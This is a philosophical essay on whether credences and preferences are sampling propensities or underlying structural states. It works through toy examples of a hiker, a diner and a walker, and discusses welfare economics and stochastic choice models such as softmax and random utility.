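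In Icard's hardest case, a hiker sees a snake and wonders whether to approach it. Venomous snakes are rare in the area, so if she imagined a few outcomes in proportion to their probability, they would probably all be harmless. Yet most people think of danger at once. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) explain this by utility-weighted sampling, in which people draw extreme outcomes far more often than their probability warrants. This ensures that people consider rare disasters even when they draw only a few samples. They estimate that a driver tempted to text would need 700 million ordinary samples for an even chance of imagining a disaster, whereas a single utility-weighted sample would be over 99 per cent likely to produce one. A fuller version, *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu 2018), uses the same model to explain biases in memory and in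 several kinds of choice.

A made-up example shows how this can be sensible. Suppose a close look at a harmless snake is worth 1 to the hiker, approaching a dangerous one is worth −1,000, and 1 per cent of snakes are dangerous. The expected value of approaching is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so she should stay away. But if she decided from one ordinary sample, she would approach 99 per cent of the time.

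Now suppose that she draws each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility. The ratio of harmless to dangerous snakes is then 0.99 to 10, so about 91 per cent of her samples are dangerous snakes. She has to correct for this to avoid exaggerating the danger. *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) presents the method as a form of importance sampling, a statistical technique that multiplies each sampled value by the outcome's true probability and divides it by the probability of drawing it. After the correction, a harmless snake counts as about +11 and a dangerous one as about −11. Their average, with 9 per cent harmless and 91 per cent dangerous, is again −9. Because the two corrected values are equal in size, she could simply count the samples for and against.

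The dispositional view has trouble allowing that her credence that the snake is dangerous is 1 per cent and that her sampling overweights the danger, though this seems a natural way to describe her. Icard asks, "Overweighted with respect to what?" We can check the accuracy of her samples against the actual proportion of dangerous snakes, but that proportion doesn't settle what she believes. If the sampling distorts her own credence of 1 per cent, then that credence is a further state behind the sampling. This gives us a structural model of belief, because the dispositional view was supposed to do without any such state.

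Icard tentatively answers that the weighted propensity is her credence, and that her mind treats the danger as likely even if she would call it unlikely on reflection. In support, he points out that the propensity guides what she does, as a credence should, and that people also overestimate extreme events in their explicit judgements. He compares this propensity to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, a belief-like attitude that produces automatic reactions and resists rational control. For example, a museum visitor may flinch at a snake behind glass and still walk up to it.

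This answer still treats credences as sampling propensities, but credences are supposed to combine with utilities, and these samples already have the utilities built in. If we give the hiker a credence of 91 per cent and leave the utility of a dangerous encounter at −1,000, the expected value of approaching comes out near −910 instead of −9. To describe her decision correctly, we must either return to a credence of 1 per cent or keep 91 per cent and shrink the stakes so that the two outcomes count equally. Both descriptions fit what she does. Icard can choose the second, but he then has to revise what she wants as well as what she believes.

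### Idle thoughts and easy questions

A propensity to produce a thought counts as a credence only if the thought also feeds into decisions in the right way. Icard imagines that, by some quirk, he keeps picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare's sonnets. He wouldn't act on this, and it would be odd to say he has a high credence that snakes recite poetry. Icard admits that it is hard to say in general which thoughts feed into decisions in the right way.

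Very easy questions raise a different difficulty. Take a die with five red faces and one green face, and ask someone which colour will come up. Practically every adult says red. If people answered from one sample, they would say green one time in six. If they used the majority of three, they would say green with probability

3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 2/27

or about one time in fourteen. (Icard's preprint gives 1/54, which is too low.) It would take nine samples to bring the rate under 1 per cent. It is more plausible that people see that red is the best answer and don't sample at all, although Icard notes that when they guess many times in a row they do sometimes spread their guesses between the colours.

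Other judgements don't seem to involve sampling either. Icard thinks it very likely that P and NP, two classes of computational problems, are different. He bases this view on expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not on imagining more situations in which they differ than in which they coincide. He therefore expects sampling mainly where a problem is fairly hard but not too hard and the person has a rich intuitive model of the subject, though he acknowledges that this is still vague. Choosing between two familiar dishes might qualify, but choosing between a favourite dish and one she hates would be more like the die.

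### From the weather to tastes

Under Rule B, the walker's choices vary only because she is unsure about the world. When she imagines an afternoon, the weather varies from one sample to the next, but the utility of a dry walk without an umbrella is always 10, so Rule B does not make her preferences into propensities.

Even so, adding an option can change her choices dramatically. Icard gives an abstract example, which we can turn into a choice of footwear. Shoes are worth 9 in any weather. Sandals are worth 20 if it is dry and 0 if it is wet, and boots are worth 20 if it is wet and 0 if it is dry. Suppose she imagines one afternoon, which is dry with probability 0.4:

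| Available | Shoes | Sandals | Boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and sandals | 60% | 40% | |
| Shoes, sandals and boots | 0% | 40% | 60% |

She chooses shoes more often than sandals when boots aren't available, but never chooses shoes when they are. She still wouldn't choose shoes if she imagined more afternoons, because in any sample at least one of the sandals and the boots averages 10 or more. So sampling can produce reversals even when the utilities are fixed.

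But the boots are not a decoy, since she often wants them, and Rule B can't explain the effect of an actual decoy like the Lanzhou noodles. If the Lanzhou noodles would be less tasty than the Xi'an noodles however the evening turned out, their total is always lower. Adding them therefore never changes which dish wins, unless it also changes what the diner imagines.

Aronowitz changes the model differently, applying Icard's idea to the diner's comparisons of value, so what varies from one sample to the next is how the diner ranks the dishes. The version of Howes and colleagues' model that she uses has several kinds of noisy observation, each of which could have its own propensity. She concentrates on rankings of value because they produce the reversals and because, she argues, the choices involve little or no uncertainty about what each option will bring. Her claim about uncertainty is a fair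 description of ordering dinner, but not of Wedell's gambles.

The move from sampling states of the world to sampling values has a precedent. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, distinguishes two accounts of random choice. In one, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, a person draws a set of utilities at random and chooses the option with the highest utility. In the other, suggested by the psychologist Edward Vul, she draws a state of the world. Icard's account of credence belongs with Vul's, and Aronowitz's dispositional account of preference is closer to Thurstone's.

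Expectations and tastes may not be sharply separate in real people. Icard also discusses evidence that the brain sometimes encodes expected utilities directly, without separate records of probability and value, and that people tend to think of possibilities that are good as well as likely. If so, the same process might produce both the diner's expectations and her tastes.

### What must the propensity include?

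With two dishes, a propensity to sample rankings is a pair of probabilities, such as the diner's 60–40 in favour of the eggplant. With three dishes there are six possible rankings, each with its own probability. In the simplest case, the diner would have one fixed set of six probabilities and would ignore the Lanzhou noodles when they were not on the menu.

But a fixed set of rankings can't produce the decoy effect, which is an increase in how often she chooses the Xi'an noodles when the menu gets longer. Every ranking that puts the noodles first among the three dishes also puts them above the eggplant. So if she chooses the top dish in the ranking she draws, she can't choose the noodles more often from the long menu than from the short one, where she chose them 40 per cent of the time.

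So the menu has to affect either the rankings she draws or what she does with them. In the model that Aronowitz borrows, the chooser combines her noisy comparisons by a rule, and the dispositional account can place the preference at either of two points in this process:

- If her preference is the propensity behind each comparison, it can remain 60–40 for the eggplant on both menus. But after combining the comparisons, she may order the Xi'an noodles more often than the eggplant.
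- If her preference is the propensity to arrive at a final ranking after combining them, it changes with the menu and her orders follow it.

Aronowitz holds that the dispositional agent's choices always reflect her preferences, which is easier to defend if the preference includes the combining. Including it also brings the account closer to the older view that a preference is only a disposition to choose.

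The two views still differ, because a person can sample several times before choosing. Suppose the diner ranks the dishes on the short menu several times, with a 60 per cent chance of placing the eggplant first each time, and orders the dish that comes first in most of her rankings. She orders the eggplant 60 per cent of the time after one ranking, about 65 per cent after three and about 75 per cent after eleven. If a preference is a disposition to choose, her preference gets stronger as she takes longer over the menu. If it is a disposition to sample, her preference stays the same and she expresses it more consistently. Someone with a propensity of about 57 per cent who draws three rankings will also order the eggplant as often as someone with a propensity of 60 per cent who draws one, although their preferences differ on the sampling view.

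### Can it do the work of a preference?

A propensity to sample rankings seems to meet conditions parallel to those Icard sets for credences. It captures how the dishes compare from the diner's point of view, it can respond to experience (a bad meal would make the noodles come first less often), and it guides what she orders. The account can also cover people whose rankings never vary. Icard suggests that an ordinary, all-out belief may be a sampling propensity that produces the same possibility in every context. A firm preference for tea over coffee could likewise be a propensity that puts tea first every time.

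Preferences have other work to do, though, and some of it is harder. One job is to order the options. We might say that the diner prefers whichever of two dishes she usually ranks higher, but this doesn't always give an ordering. Suppose that she is equally likely to come up with each of these rankings, from best to worst:

- eggplant, noodles, dumplings
- noodles, dumplings, eggplant
- dumplings, eggplant, noodles

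Suppose a person draws her rankings of three dishes at random, and she ranks eggplant above noodles two times out of three, noodles above dumplings two times out of three, and dumplings above eggplant two times out of three. Each ranking is consistent, but the preferences she shows most often form a cycle. A defender of the dispositional model can accept that she has no overall ordering. It follows that we can't always translate a propensity into the kind of preference that decision theory describes.

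Utilities must also reflect how much better one option is than another, which the frequency of a ranking doesn't measure. Someone may rank $11 above $10 every time and hardly care about the difference, while someone torn between two careers may rank each first half the time and care a great deal each time. Calculating expected utility requires the sizes of these differences, so rankings alone can't replace the utilities in Rule B. The natural remedy is to let people sample utilities instead of rankings, as in Thurstone's account.

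The question of what the samples are samples *of* is also more pressing for tastes than for the weather. We can check whether the walker imagines too many wet afternoons by comparing them with the afternoons that actually occur, but there is no such outside standard for how often the diner should rank eggplant first. Aronowitz makes a related point about people who search for new theories. We naturally regard the range of possible theories as outside them, but subjective preferences should be in the agent if they are anywhere. They need not be stored there as an ordering, because a system can have a tendency without storing it. The Galton box's tendency to produce a bell curve is in the box, and consists only in how the pegs are arranged.

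Finally, one might think that a preference which varies at random can't be a rational one. Standard decision theory gives some support to this, since choosing at random between options can never do better on average than simply taking the best of them. In *Why Be Random?* (2021), Icard argues that this changes for agents with limited memory. A puzzle that the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced, which Icard retells in *Resource Rationality*, shows why. A tired driver must pass one turning and take the next to get home. Getting home is worth 4, turning too early is worth 0, and never turning leads to a hotel worth 1. At each turning he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns he gets 0, and if he never turns he gets 1. If he turns with probability 1/3 at each, he averages

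(2/3 × 1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 2/3 × 1) = 4/3

A random propensity is the best policy available to this driver, and no steady disposition behind it would serve him better. The diner's case is less clear, because she has the whole menu in front of her and nothing to keep track of. To defend her 60–40 propensity on the same grounds, one would have to show that some similar limit on her memory makes it useful.

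## If the mathematics is the same, what do the two models disagree about?

In a simplified version of the diner example, without the decoy and with new made-up numbers, eggplant has a value of 5.2 and Xi'an noodles a value of 5.0. When the diner looks at the menu, she gets one reading for each dish, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on the dish's value with a standard deviation of 1. The two draws are independent, and she orders the dish with the higher reading. Nobody has measured values like these in a real diner.

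The gap between her two readings averages 0.2 in favour of the eggplant, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that the eggplant wins is therefore

Φ(0.2 / 1.41) ≈ 0.56

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If she takes 100 readings of each dish and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the gap shrinks to 0.141, and the probability rises to about 0.92.

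A structural theorist would say that she prefers the eggplant and misjudges her own preference whenever she orders the noodles. A dispositional theorist would say that her preference is her 56–44 propensity to choose the eggplant over the noodles. On this view, the values 5.2 and 5.0 are only a convenient summary of that propensity, and 6.2 and 6.0 would do equally well.

| | One reading of each dish | Average of 100 readings |
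|---|---|---|
| Orders eggplant | 56% | 92% |
| Orders Xi'an noodles | 44% | 8% |
| Mistaken orders, structural model | 44% | 8% |
| Mistaken orders, dispositional model | 0% | 0% |

Under the structural model, extra readings keep her from making mistakes, whereas under the dispositional model she was making none to begin with, and extra readings only make her more predictable.

### The individuation problem

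Two theorists can accept the same formal model of an agent, with the same inputs, operations and probability of each choice, but attach the words "preference", "utility" and "credence" to different parts of it. They also disagree about which parts the agent has access to, so they give different accounts of how she is rational. The individuation problem is to determine which labelling is correct.

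Aronowitz argues that this must be possible, at least in principle, or theories of approximate rationality could not serve their purpose. She also thinks that almost every such theory has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent up differently.

We could predict the diner's orders without the word "preference", by saying only that she has a propensity described by two numbers, one larger than the other. But an order is a mistake only relative to something she wants. Anyone who says the theorists disagree only about a word must therefore either stop asking how often she goes wrong or accept both 44 per cent and zero as answers.

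### Three ways to be rational

Aronowitz compares the two agents with the ideal agent of decision theory on three counts:

| | Ideal agent | Structural agent | Dispositional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences satisfy IIA | Yes | Yes | No, or IIA doesn't apply |
| Intra-internally rational | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices always reflect preferences | Yes | No | Yes |

The verdicts on IIA are the least straightforward. Aronowitz suggests that applying IIA to a propensity may be a category mistake, since IIA is a condition on orderings. We could instead apply it to the separate rankings that the diner draws. *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality* describes conditions of this kind as constraints on sequences of preferences that don't substantively constrain any single preference, so we would have to compare rankings from different occasions. But if the toy diner ranks the two dishes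 once from a short menu and once from a longer one, the rankings will disagree, and so violate IIA, on about 49 per cent of occasions, even if the extra dish has no effect on her.

It makes more sense to say that she prefers whichever dish she ranks higher more often. Aronowitz points out that an ordering extracted from a propensity need not match the ordering of the underlying values, because sampling can be biased. She concludes that the dispositional agent typically fails IIA, but the mismatch alone doesn't show this. Suppose a bias adds 0.5 to every reading of the noodles. The diner now ranks the noodles higher 58 per cent of the time, against the underlying values, but she does so on every menu, so she satisfies IIA. She violates it only if her propensity changes with the menu, say from 56–44 to 45–55 when the Lanzhou noodles appear. A decoy could have this effect, provided her preference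 includes the way she combines her comparisons.

The structural agent satisfies IIA only because the theorist has given her fixed values. A theorist could equally well give her hidden values that shift with the menu.

Intra-internal rationality means choosing as well as possible given limited access to one's own preferences and beliefs. The structural diner has only one reading of each dish, and the readings are equally noisy, so neither she nor anyone else with those readings could do better for her than to order the dish with the higher one. The dispositional diner's access to her own preferences isn't limited in this way. According to Aronowitz, an ideal observer could extract the distribution implicit in her sampling and answer as she would after infinitely many samples. In the toy case, this observer would order the eggplant every time.

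Aronowitz tentatively says that this would be better by the diner's own standards, because something seems to have gone wrong if more sampling doesn't improve behaviour. The argument is convincing for the walker with the umbrella, because the walker can be right or wrong about the actual weather. For tastes, whether it is convincing depends on why the readings vary.

Suppose the diner would always get 5.2 units of enjoyment from the eggplant and 5.0 from the noodles, and her readings vary because she is bad at predicting this. If she orders from single readings, she gets 5.11 units on average, while the observer, who always orders the eggplant, would get her 5.2. Suppose instead that her appetite changes from one evening to the next, and each reading is correct for that night. Ordering from single readings then gets her about 5.67 units on average. The observer still gets her only 5.2, because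 the observer orders the eggplant even on evenings when she would enjoy the noodles more. Both possibilities are compatible with the claim that her preference is a propensity.

Her habits might help settle what her own standards are. If she takes extra readings whenever a choice matters to her, she already treats more sampling as an improvement, so the observer does better by a standard she accepts. If she always goes with her first reading and is content with it, it is harder to see what standard the observer would be meeting.

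The comparison is also uneven. Aronowitz measures the structural agent against an observer who has the same limited information, and the dispositional agent against one who can sample without limit. The second observer would outdo the structural agent too. The justification for treating the agents differently is that the structural agent's barrier excuses her. But a dispositional diner who has time for only one reading is also limited, and if we excuse lack of time as we do lack of access, she too may be choosing as well as she can.

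On the third count, the dispositional agent succeeds more easily than the structural diner, who can fail with any order. A 56–44 propensity allows for both dishes, so no single order can conflict with it. The dispositional agent fails only if a long run of orders departs from that propensity, such as noodles nine times out of ten, or if she slips after ranking the dishes, such as by pointing to the wrong line of the menu.

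### A rational agent inside a shell

The difference between 44 per cent and zero matters most to someone who has to choose on the diner's behalf. A cook who accepts the structural model and wants to give her what she prefers should always send out the eggplant, even on evenings when she would have asked for noodles. If he accepts the dispositional model, her choices contain no mistakes for him to correct. Economists face a similar decision when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally count people as better off when their preferences are better satisfied, which requires preferences that stay the same across contexts.

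*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment that shows the difficulty. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received a mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

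Many behavioural economists respond by treating some choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, and measure welfare by how well those preferences are satisfied. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a version of this method, calls it preference purification. According to Infante and colleagues, it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has coherent preferences that don't depend on context, and the shell distorts them when the person chooses.

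To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but no limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his information and values may still not determine which is better overall. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards whichever is more prominent. Removing Joe's errors therefore need not leave him with a context-independent preference.

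A defender of purification could insist that a rational agent must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent some rankings that his reasons don't support. Infante and colleagues reply that an invented ranking would be latent in Joe only in the most tenuous sense.

Suppose the toy diner has a habit like Joe's, and adds 0.5 to every reading of whichever dish the restaurant displays at the front. With single readings, she orders the eggplant 69 per cent of the time when it is at the front and 42 per cent of the time when the noodles are. With averages of 100 readings, she orders it almost always when it is at the front and about 2 per cent of the time when the noodles are. More sampling reduces the noise but makes her choices depend more on the display. A structural theorist can call the extra 0.5 a distortion of her real values, while a dispositional theorist can count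 it as part of what she is disposed to prefer.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, people often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. The ranking of tariffs by price does not depend on anyone's judgement, and neither does the ranking of Wedell's gambles by expected value. No such independent ranking exists for cake and fruit, or for eggplant and noodles.

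### How far the parallel goes

The inner rational agent and the structural agent both have a stable preference that choices reveal imperfectly, so on either model a person can choose wrongly by her own standard. This is the similarity that matters most for welfare. If the argument about SuperReasoner succeeds, it gives us reason to doubt that such a preference always exists, which counts against the structural model as well.

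The two pictures locate the person's rationality differently, though. In the picture that Infante and colleagues criticise, the inner agent can work out what it wants, but the psychological machinery that supplies its information and carries out its decisions is faulty. In the structural model, the decision-maker doesn't know what she wants. When she orders the noodles, she gets something she likes less, even though she has reasoned correctly.

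This weakens their criticism that behavioural economists never describe the correct reasoning that is supposed to produce purified preferences. Howes and colleagues describe in detail how their chooser should reason from noisy observations. But the criticism still applies to the hidden utilities, because Howes and colleagues don't explain where these come from or why they should be coherent.

Infante and colleagues also aren't defending the dispositional model, since they don't claim that a preference is a propensity. They would rather do normative economics without depending on the preferences behind people's choices, for example by valuing people's opportunities to choose. For economists who want to keep more of the traditional framework, they suggest "regularisation", which means fitting untidy choices to a coherent model for convenience. A model of unemployment may have to assign one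 home address to someone who has two, without claiming that it is the person's real home. Similarly, an economist could represent the toy diner as preferring eggplant without claiming to have discovered this about her.

### Cake, fruit and the mirror

Beck (2022) reports in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that Hausman agrees there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. Hausman's example is a person who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it and regrets them afterwards. From these facts, he argues, we can infer that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that some part of her has already weighed everything up and reached that conclusion.

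Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), fills in the details of the example. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but he also thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted an earlier decision that left him with too little money to buy it. To say that he really prefers fruit, we must assume that he weighs these concerns correctly at the mirror and incorrectly in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which occasion better represents his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when we ask.

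They also argue that the idea of a correct weighting doesn't help explain Joe's behaviour. If prominent displays attract attention, and attention affects how heavily he weighs each consideration, we already know why he chooses as he does. Likewise, the extra 0.5 accounts for the toy diner's orders whether or not we call it a distortion. This seems right as a claim about explaining choices, but the label might still have another use, for instance if it identified the dish the diner would enjoy more.

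Beck tries to define purified preferences without assuming any hidden process. They are the preferences of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes are coherent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. Someone who intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her is incoherent if she doesn't intend to choose the fruit. Replacing her intention to have cake would make her coherent at little cost. (Beck's term for this coherence is "structural rationality", which has nothing to do with the structural model.)

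Beck suggests that one could apply the definition by finding the expected utility model that comes closest to the person's actual choices. For the toy diner this would be a model that ranks the eggplant first, since that ranking agrees with 56 per cent of her orders and the opposite ranking with 44 per cent. So even a dispositional theorist could use an ordering to judge her welfare, as long as the theorist didn't claim that she had that ordering all along. Beck acknowledges that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close, and that it isn't obvious why the preferences of an imaginary person should matter to the welfare of the real one. The first difficulty would arise for Joe if he could become coherent just as easily by relaxing his resolution to eat healthily as by giving up the cake.

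Hausman has a further reason to separate preferences from welfare. Infante and colleagues explain that he treats a person's preferences as evidence about what is good for her, and denies that satisfying them is what makes her better off. A cook could accept the dispositional model, agree that an order for noodles is no mistake, and still think the diner would be better off with the eggplant. He would need to know more than her preference to decide what to serve.

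### Welfare without true preferences

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts approaches to welfare by which assumption they keep when people's choices change with the context. Some keep normative context-independence, which holds that the preferences that count for welfare stay fixed, and others keep consumer sovereignty, which gives authority to people's own choices. Similarly, the structural model keeps preferences stable and lets choices depart from them, while the dispositional model keeps preferences tied to choices.

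The economist Douglas Bernheim has an example in which relabelling a model changes its implications for welfare. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016), people choose the option with the highest score *s* among those whose other score, *u*, exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the threshold is 5:

| | *s* | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | 4 | 9 |
| Xi'an noodles | 8 | 6 |

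Both dishes pass the threshold, so the diner orders the noodles. Bernheim's characters Norman, Norma and their daughter Felicity all predict this order, but they interpret *u* and *s* differently. Norman thinks that *u* measures how good an option is for the diner and *s* measures how much it stands out. On his view, she settled for a dish that was good enough and caught her eye, although the eggplant would have been better. Norma thinks the reverse, so on her view the diner noticed both dishes and chose the better one. Felicity thinks that *s* and *u* are two conflicting sets of preferences.

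This is very close to the individuation problem, but the two disputes are about different things. Norman and Norma disagree about which of two scores represents the person's good, while structural and dispositional theorists disagree about whether the preference is a set of values or a tendency to sample them. Bernheim suggests that self-reported well-being might help decide between the scores if it were related to only one of them, but he expects it to be related to both because attractive options tend to stand out.

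Bernheim doubts that people have "true preferences" for economists to discover. At a given moment he might be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well off he is. He has to construct a judgement when he makes a choice or when somebody asks. Fairly consistent judgements show only that he constructs them in similar ways on different occasions. This view has much in common with the dispositional model, since neither requires a stored ordering. But a dispositional theorist would say that the diner has a preference even when she isn't thinking about food, because her preference is her standing tendency to rank the dishes as she does.

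Bernheim proposes two steps for measuring welfare without true preferences. The first is to set aside choices that are mistakes. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstands her options, given the information available to her, and would choose differently if she understood them. Suppose Norma has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, but now misremembers the pears as bananas and picks the yellow box. She has made a mistake if she likes apples better than pears, but if she likes pears better, she has chosen correctly for a bad reason. Regret alone doesn't establish a mistake, because she may have changed her mind, but if she says "I forgot there were pears in this box", that is good evidence of one.

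The second step is to compare options using the choices that remain, even if they conflict. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If someone values an object at various amounts between $3 and $5, and none of these valuations is a mistake, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her and doesn't try to find the correct figure within that range.

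Economists still disagree about whether methods of this kind avoid assuming an inner rational agent. In a later symposium on his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintained that most normative behavioural economics assumes one without psychological support. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers the book's criticisms and points out limitations in Sugden's own approach. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* takes a position between them, arguing that the criticised accounts are minimally plausible only if we rethink why choices should count as a measure of welfare.

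The toy diner raises a different difficulty at the first step. If the dispositional model is right, her orders involve no misunderstanding, so they all count. Since she sometimes orders each dish when the other is available, neither is better for her by Bernheim's criterion. This would hold even if she averaged 100 readings and ordered the eggplant 92 per cent of the time.

If the structural model is right, we have to decide whether the diner's values are information available to her. She can't read them accurately, which suggests that they aren't. But Bernheim counts what Norma saw in the yellow box as available to her, even though she couldn't recall it. If we treat the diner's values in the same way, her orders for noodles are mistakes, and once we set them aside the eggplant is better. So Bernheim's method can do without true preferences, but applying it to this diner requires deciding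 whether she has misread anything. He allows economists to work out the consequences of several views about which choices count. The cook would always serve eggplant on one view and have no reason to favour either dish on the other.

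## Where else do identical choices allow different accounts of the chooser?

Two people can agree on every step by which the diner reaches her order and still disagree about whether she misread her preferences. Many other disputes about behaviour look like this one, but some are about the steps. Suppose one diner reads each dish's score from a card in bad light, while another has no card and simply finds one dish or the other coming to mind. If both order the eggplant 56 per cent of the time, we can't tell from their orders so far which diner is which, but a brighter lamp would change only the first diner's orders. This is a case of mimicry, in which different mechanisms have produced the same data and more data may separate them.

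In relabelling, people describe a single mechanism in two ways without disagreeing about any further fact about it. The individuation problem for the toy diner is a case of relabelling. A structural theorist who adds that the diner's brain stores the values 5.2 and 5.0 goes beyond relabelling and makes a claim about the mechanism.

### Several routes to 73 per cent

The softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule, is a standard formula for choices that vary. It gives each option a probability proportional to e^(*u*/λ), where *u* is the option's utility and λ is the noise scale. Suppose the eggplant has utility 1, the noodles have utility 0 and λ is 1. Since e¹ is 2.718 and e⁰ is 1, the diner orders the eggplant with probability 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, and the noodles with probability 0.27. At least four theories of choice predict these same probabilities.

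In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce took as an axiom that the probability of choosing the eggplant from a menu equals the probability of choosing any dish from a given part of the menu that includes the eggplant, multiplied by the probability of choosing the eggplant when only that part is on offer. This implies that the odds between two dishes are the same on every menu that contains both. We can therefore give each dish a strength, so that the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of the menu. If the eggplant is 2.718 times as strong as the noodles, the probability of choosing it from a menu of the two is 0.73. The utilities in the softmax rule are the logarithms of these strengths.

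In a random utility model, each dish's utility receives a random addition on each occasion, and the diner takes whichever dish then has the higher total. The economist Daniel McFadden, in a 1973 paper on logit analysis, used additions from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an addition falls below *x* with probability exp(−e^(−*x*)). Call the eggplant's addition ε and write *t* for e^(−ε), which has density e^(−*t*). The eggplant wins if the noodles' addition is below ε + 1, and this has probability e^(−*t*/e). Averaging over all values of *t* gives

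∫ e^(−*t*) × e^(−*t*/e) d*t* = 1 / (1 + 1/e) ≈ 0.73

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the rule from the cost of paying attention. Suppose the diner knows that one dish is worth 1 and the other 0, and at first thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. She can look into the matter as closely as she likes, but pays in proportion to the uncertainty she removes. If she ends up choosing the better dish with probability *q*, her remaining uncertainty is the entropy H(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and her initial uncertainty was ln 2. With a cost of 1 per unit, she maximises

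*q* − [ln 2 − H(*q*)]

The slope of this expression is 1 − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is zero when the odds are 2.718 to 1, so *q* is again 0.73.

In the last theory, she randomises on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015), Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki describe a chooser who selects the probability of each option, balancing expected utility against a penalty for concentrating on one. With one natural choice of penalty, she maximises *p* + H(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the eggplant. This differs from the inattentive diner's expression only by the constant ln 2, so the same *p* maximises both. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that rules of this kind correspond to a form of caution in someone who is uncertain about her own true utility.

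### How the accounts come apart

These theories describe different mechanisms that mimic one another, and their predictions diverge when the situation changes. Suppose the menu lists the same noodles twice, once in a blue bowl and once in a white one. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the eggplant and each bowl at 2.718 to 1, so the eggplant's share falls to 2.718/4.718, or 58 per cent. It also falls to 58 per cent for the deliberate randomiser, who now has another option to spread her choices over, and in the random utility model if each bowl has its own independent noise. An inattentive diner who knows that both bowls hold the same food has nothing more to learn, so she still orders the eggplant 73 per cent of the time.

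With two dishes again, suppose she learns that the eggplant is better on 60 per cent of evenings. On those evenings the inattentive diner now chooses it about 87 per cent of the time, because she needs less evidence to do so. If it were better on more than 73 per cent of evenings, she would stop looking and always order it. The other theories still predict 73 per cent, as long as tonight's utilities are 1 and 0.

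A free, reliable tip about which dish is better would make the inattentive diner choose correctly every time. It would be useless to the deliberate randomiser, who already knows which is better and would willingly let a machine with 73–27 odds order for her. She values the mixture at about 1.31 (an expected utility of 0.73 plus an entropy of 0.58) and the certainty of eggplant at only 1.

Adding an option can make an inattentive chooser more likely to pick one of the existing options, because it can give her a reason to look more closely. A random utility model can't produce this decoy effect, because it amounts to a fixed set of rankings, each with its own probability.

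Other differences are much harder to detect. The toy diner's noise followed an ordinary bell curve instead of an extreme-value distribution. If we scale the bell curve so that the diner still chooses the better dish 73 per cent of the time when the utility gap is 1, the diner chooses it 89 per cent of the time when the gap is 2, compared with 88 per cent under softmax. It would take several thousand choices to tell these apart.

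Sampling can also produce the original numbers, if someone's samples give one of two answers 73 per cent of the time and each guess is based on a single sample. Softmax gives the same result if the value of each answer is the logarithm of its probability. Icard finds sampling the more plausible mechanism, because a brain that literally followed the softmax rule would have to work out the probabilities exactly before adding noise. He notes that Luce meant the rule only as a description of behaviour.

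In an appendix, Icard describes a way to tell the two apart, and the earlier choice of footwear has the same pattern as his example. With a 0.4 chance of dry weather, shoes have an expected utility of 9, sandals 8 and boots 12. In the version of softmax that Icard compares with sampling, and with the noise scale at 1, people choose in proportion to these figures:

| | Shoes | Sandals | Boots |
|---|---|---|---|
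| Softmax, no boots | 53% | 47% | |
| Softmax, all three | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| One sample, no boots | 60% | 40% | |
| One sample, all three | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Under softmax, adding boots leaves the odds between shoes and sandals at 9 to 8, as Luce's axiom requires. Someone who samples the weather, however, stops choosing shoes once boots are available. If people did this, softmax could not be the mechanism. But a structural theorist could accept that result as readily as Icard, since it wouldn't show whether the walker's credence is her propensity to sample or something that underlies that propensity.

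### Whose randomness is it?

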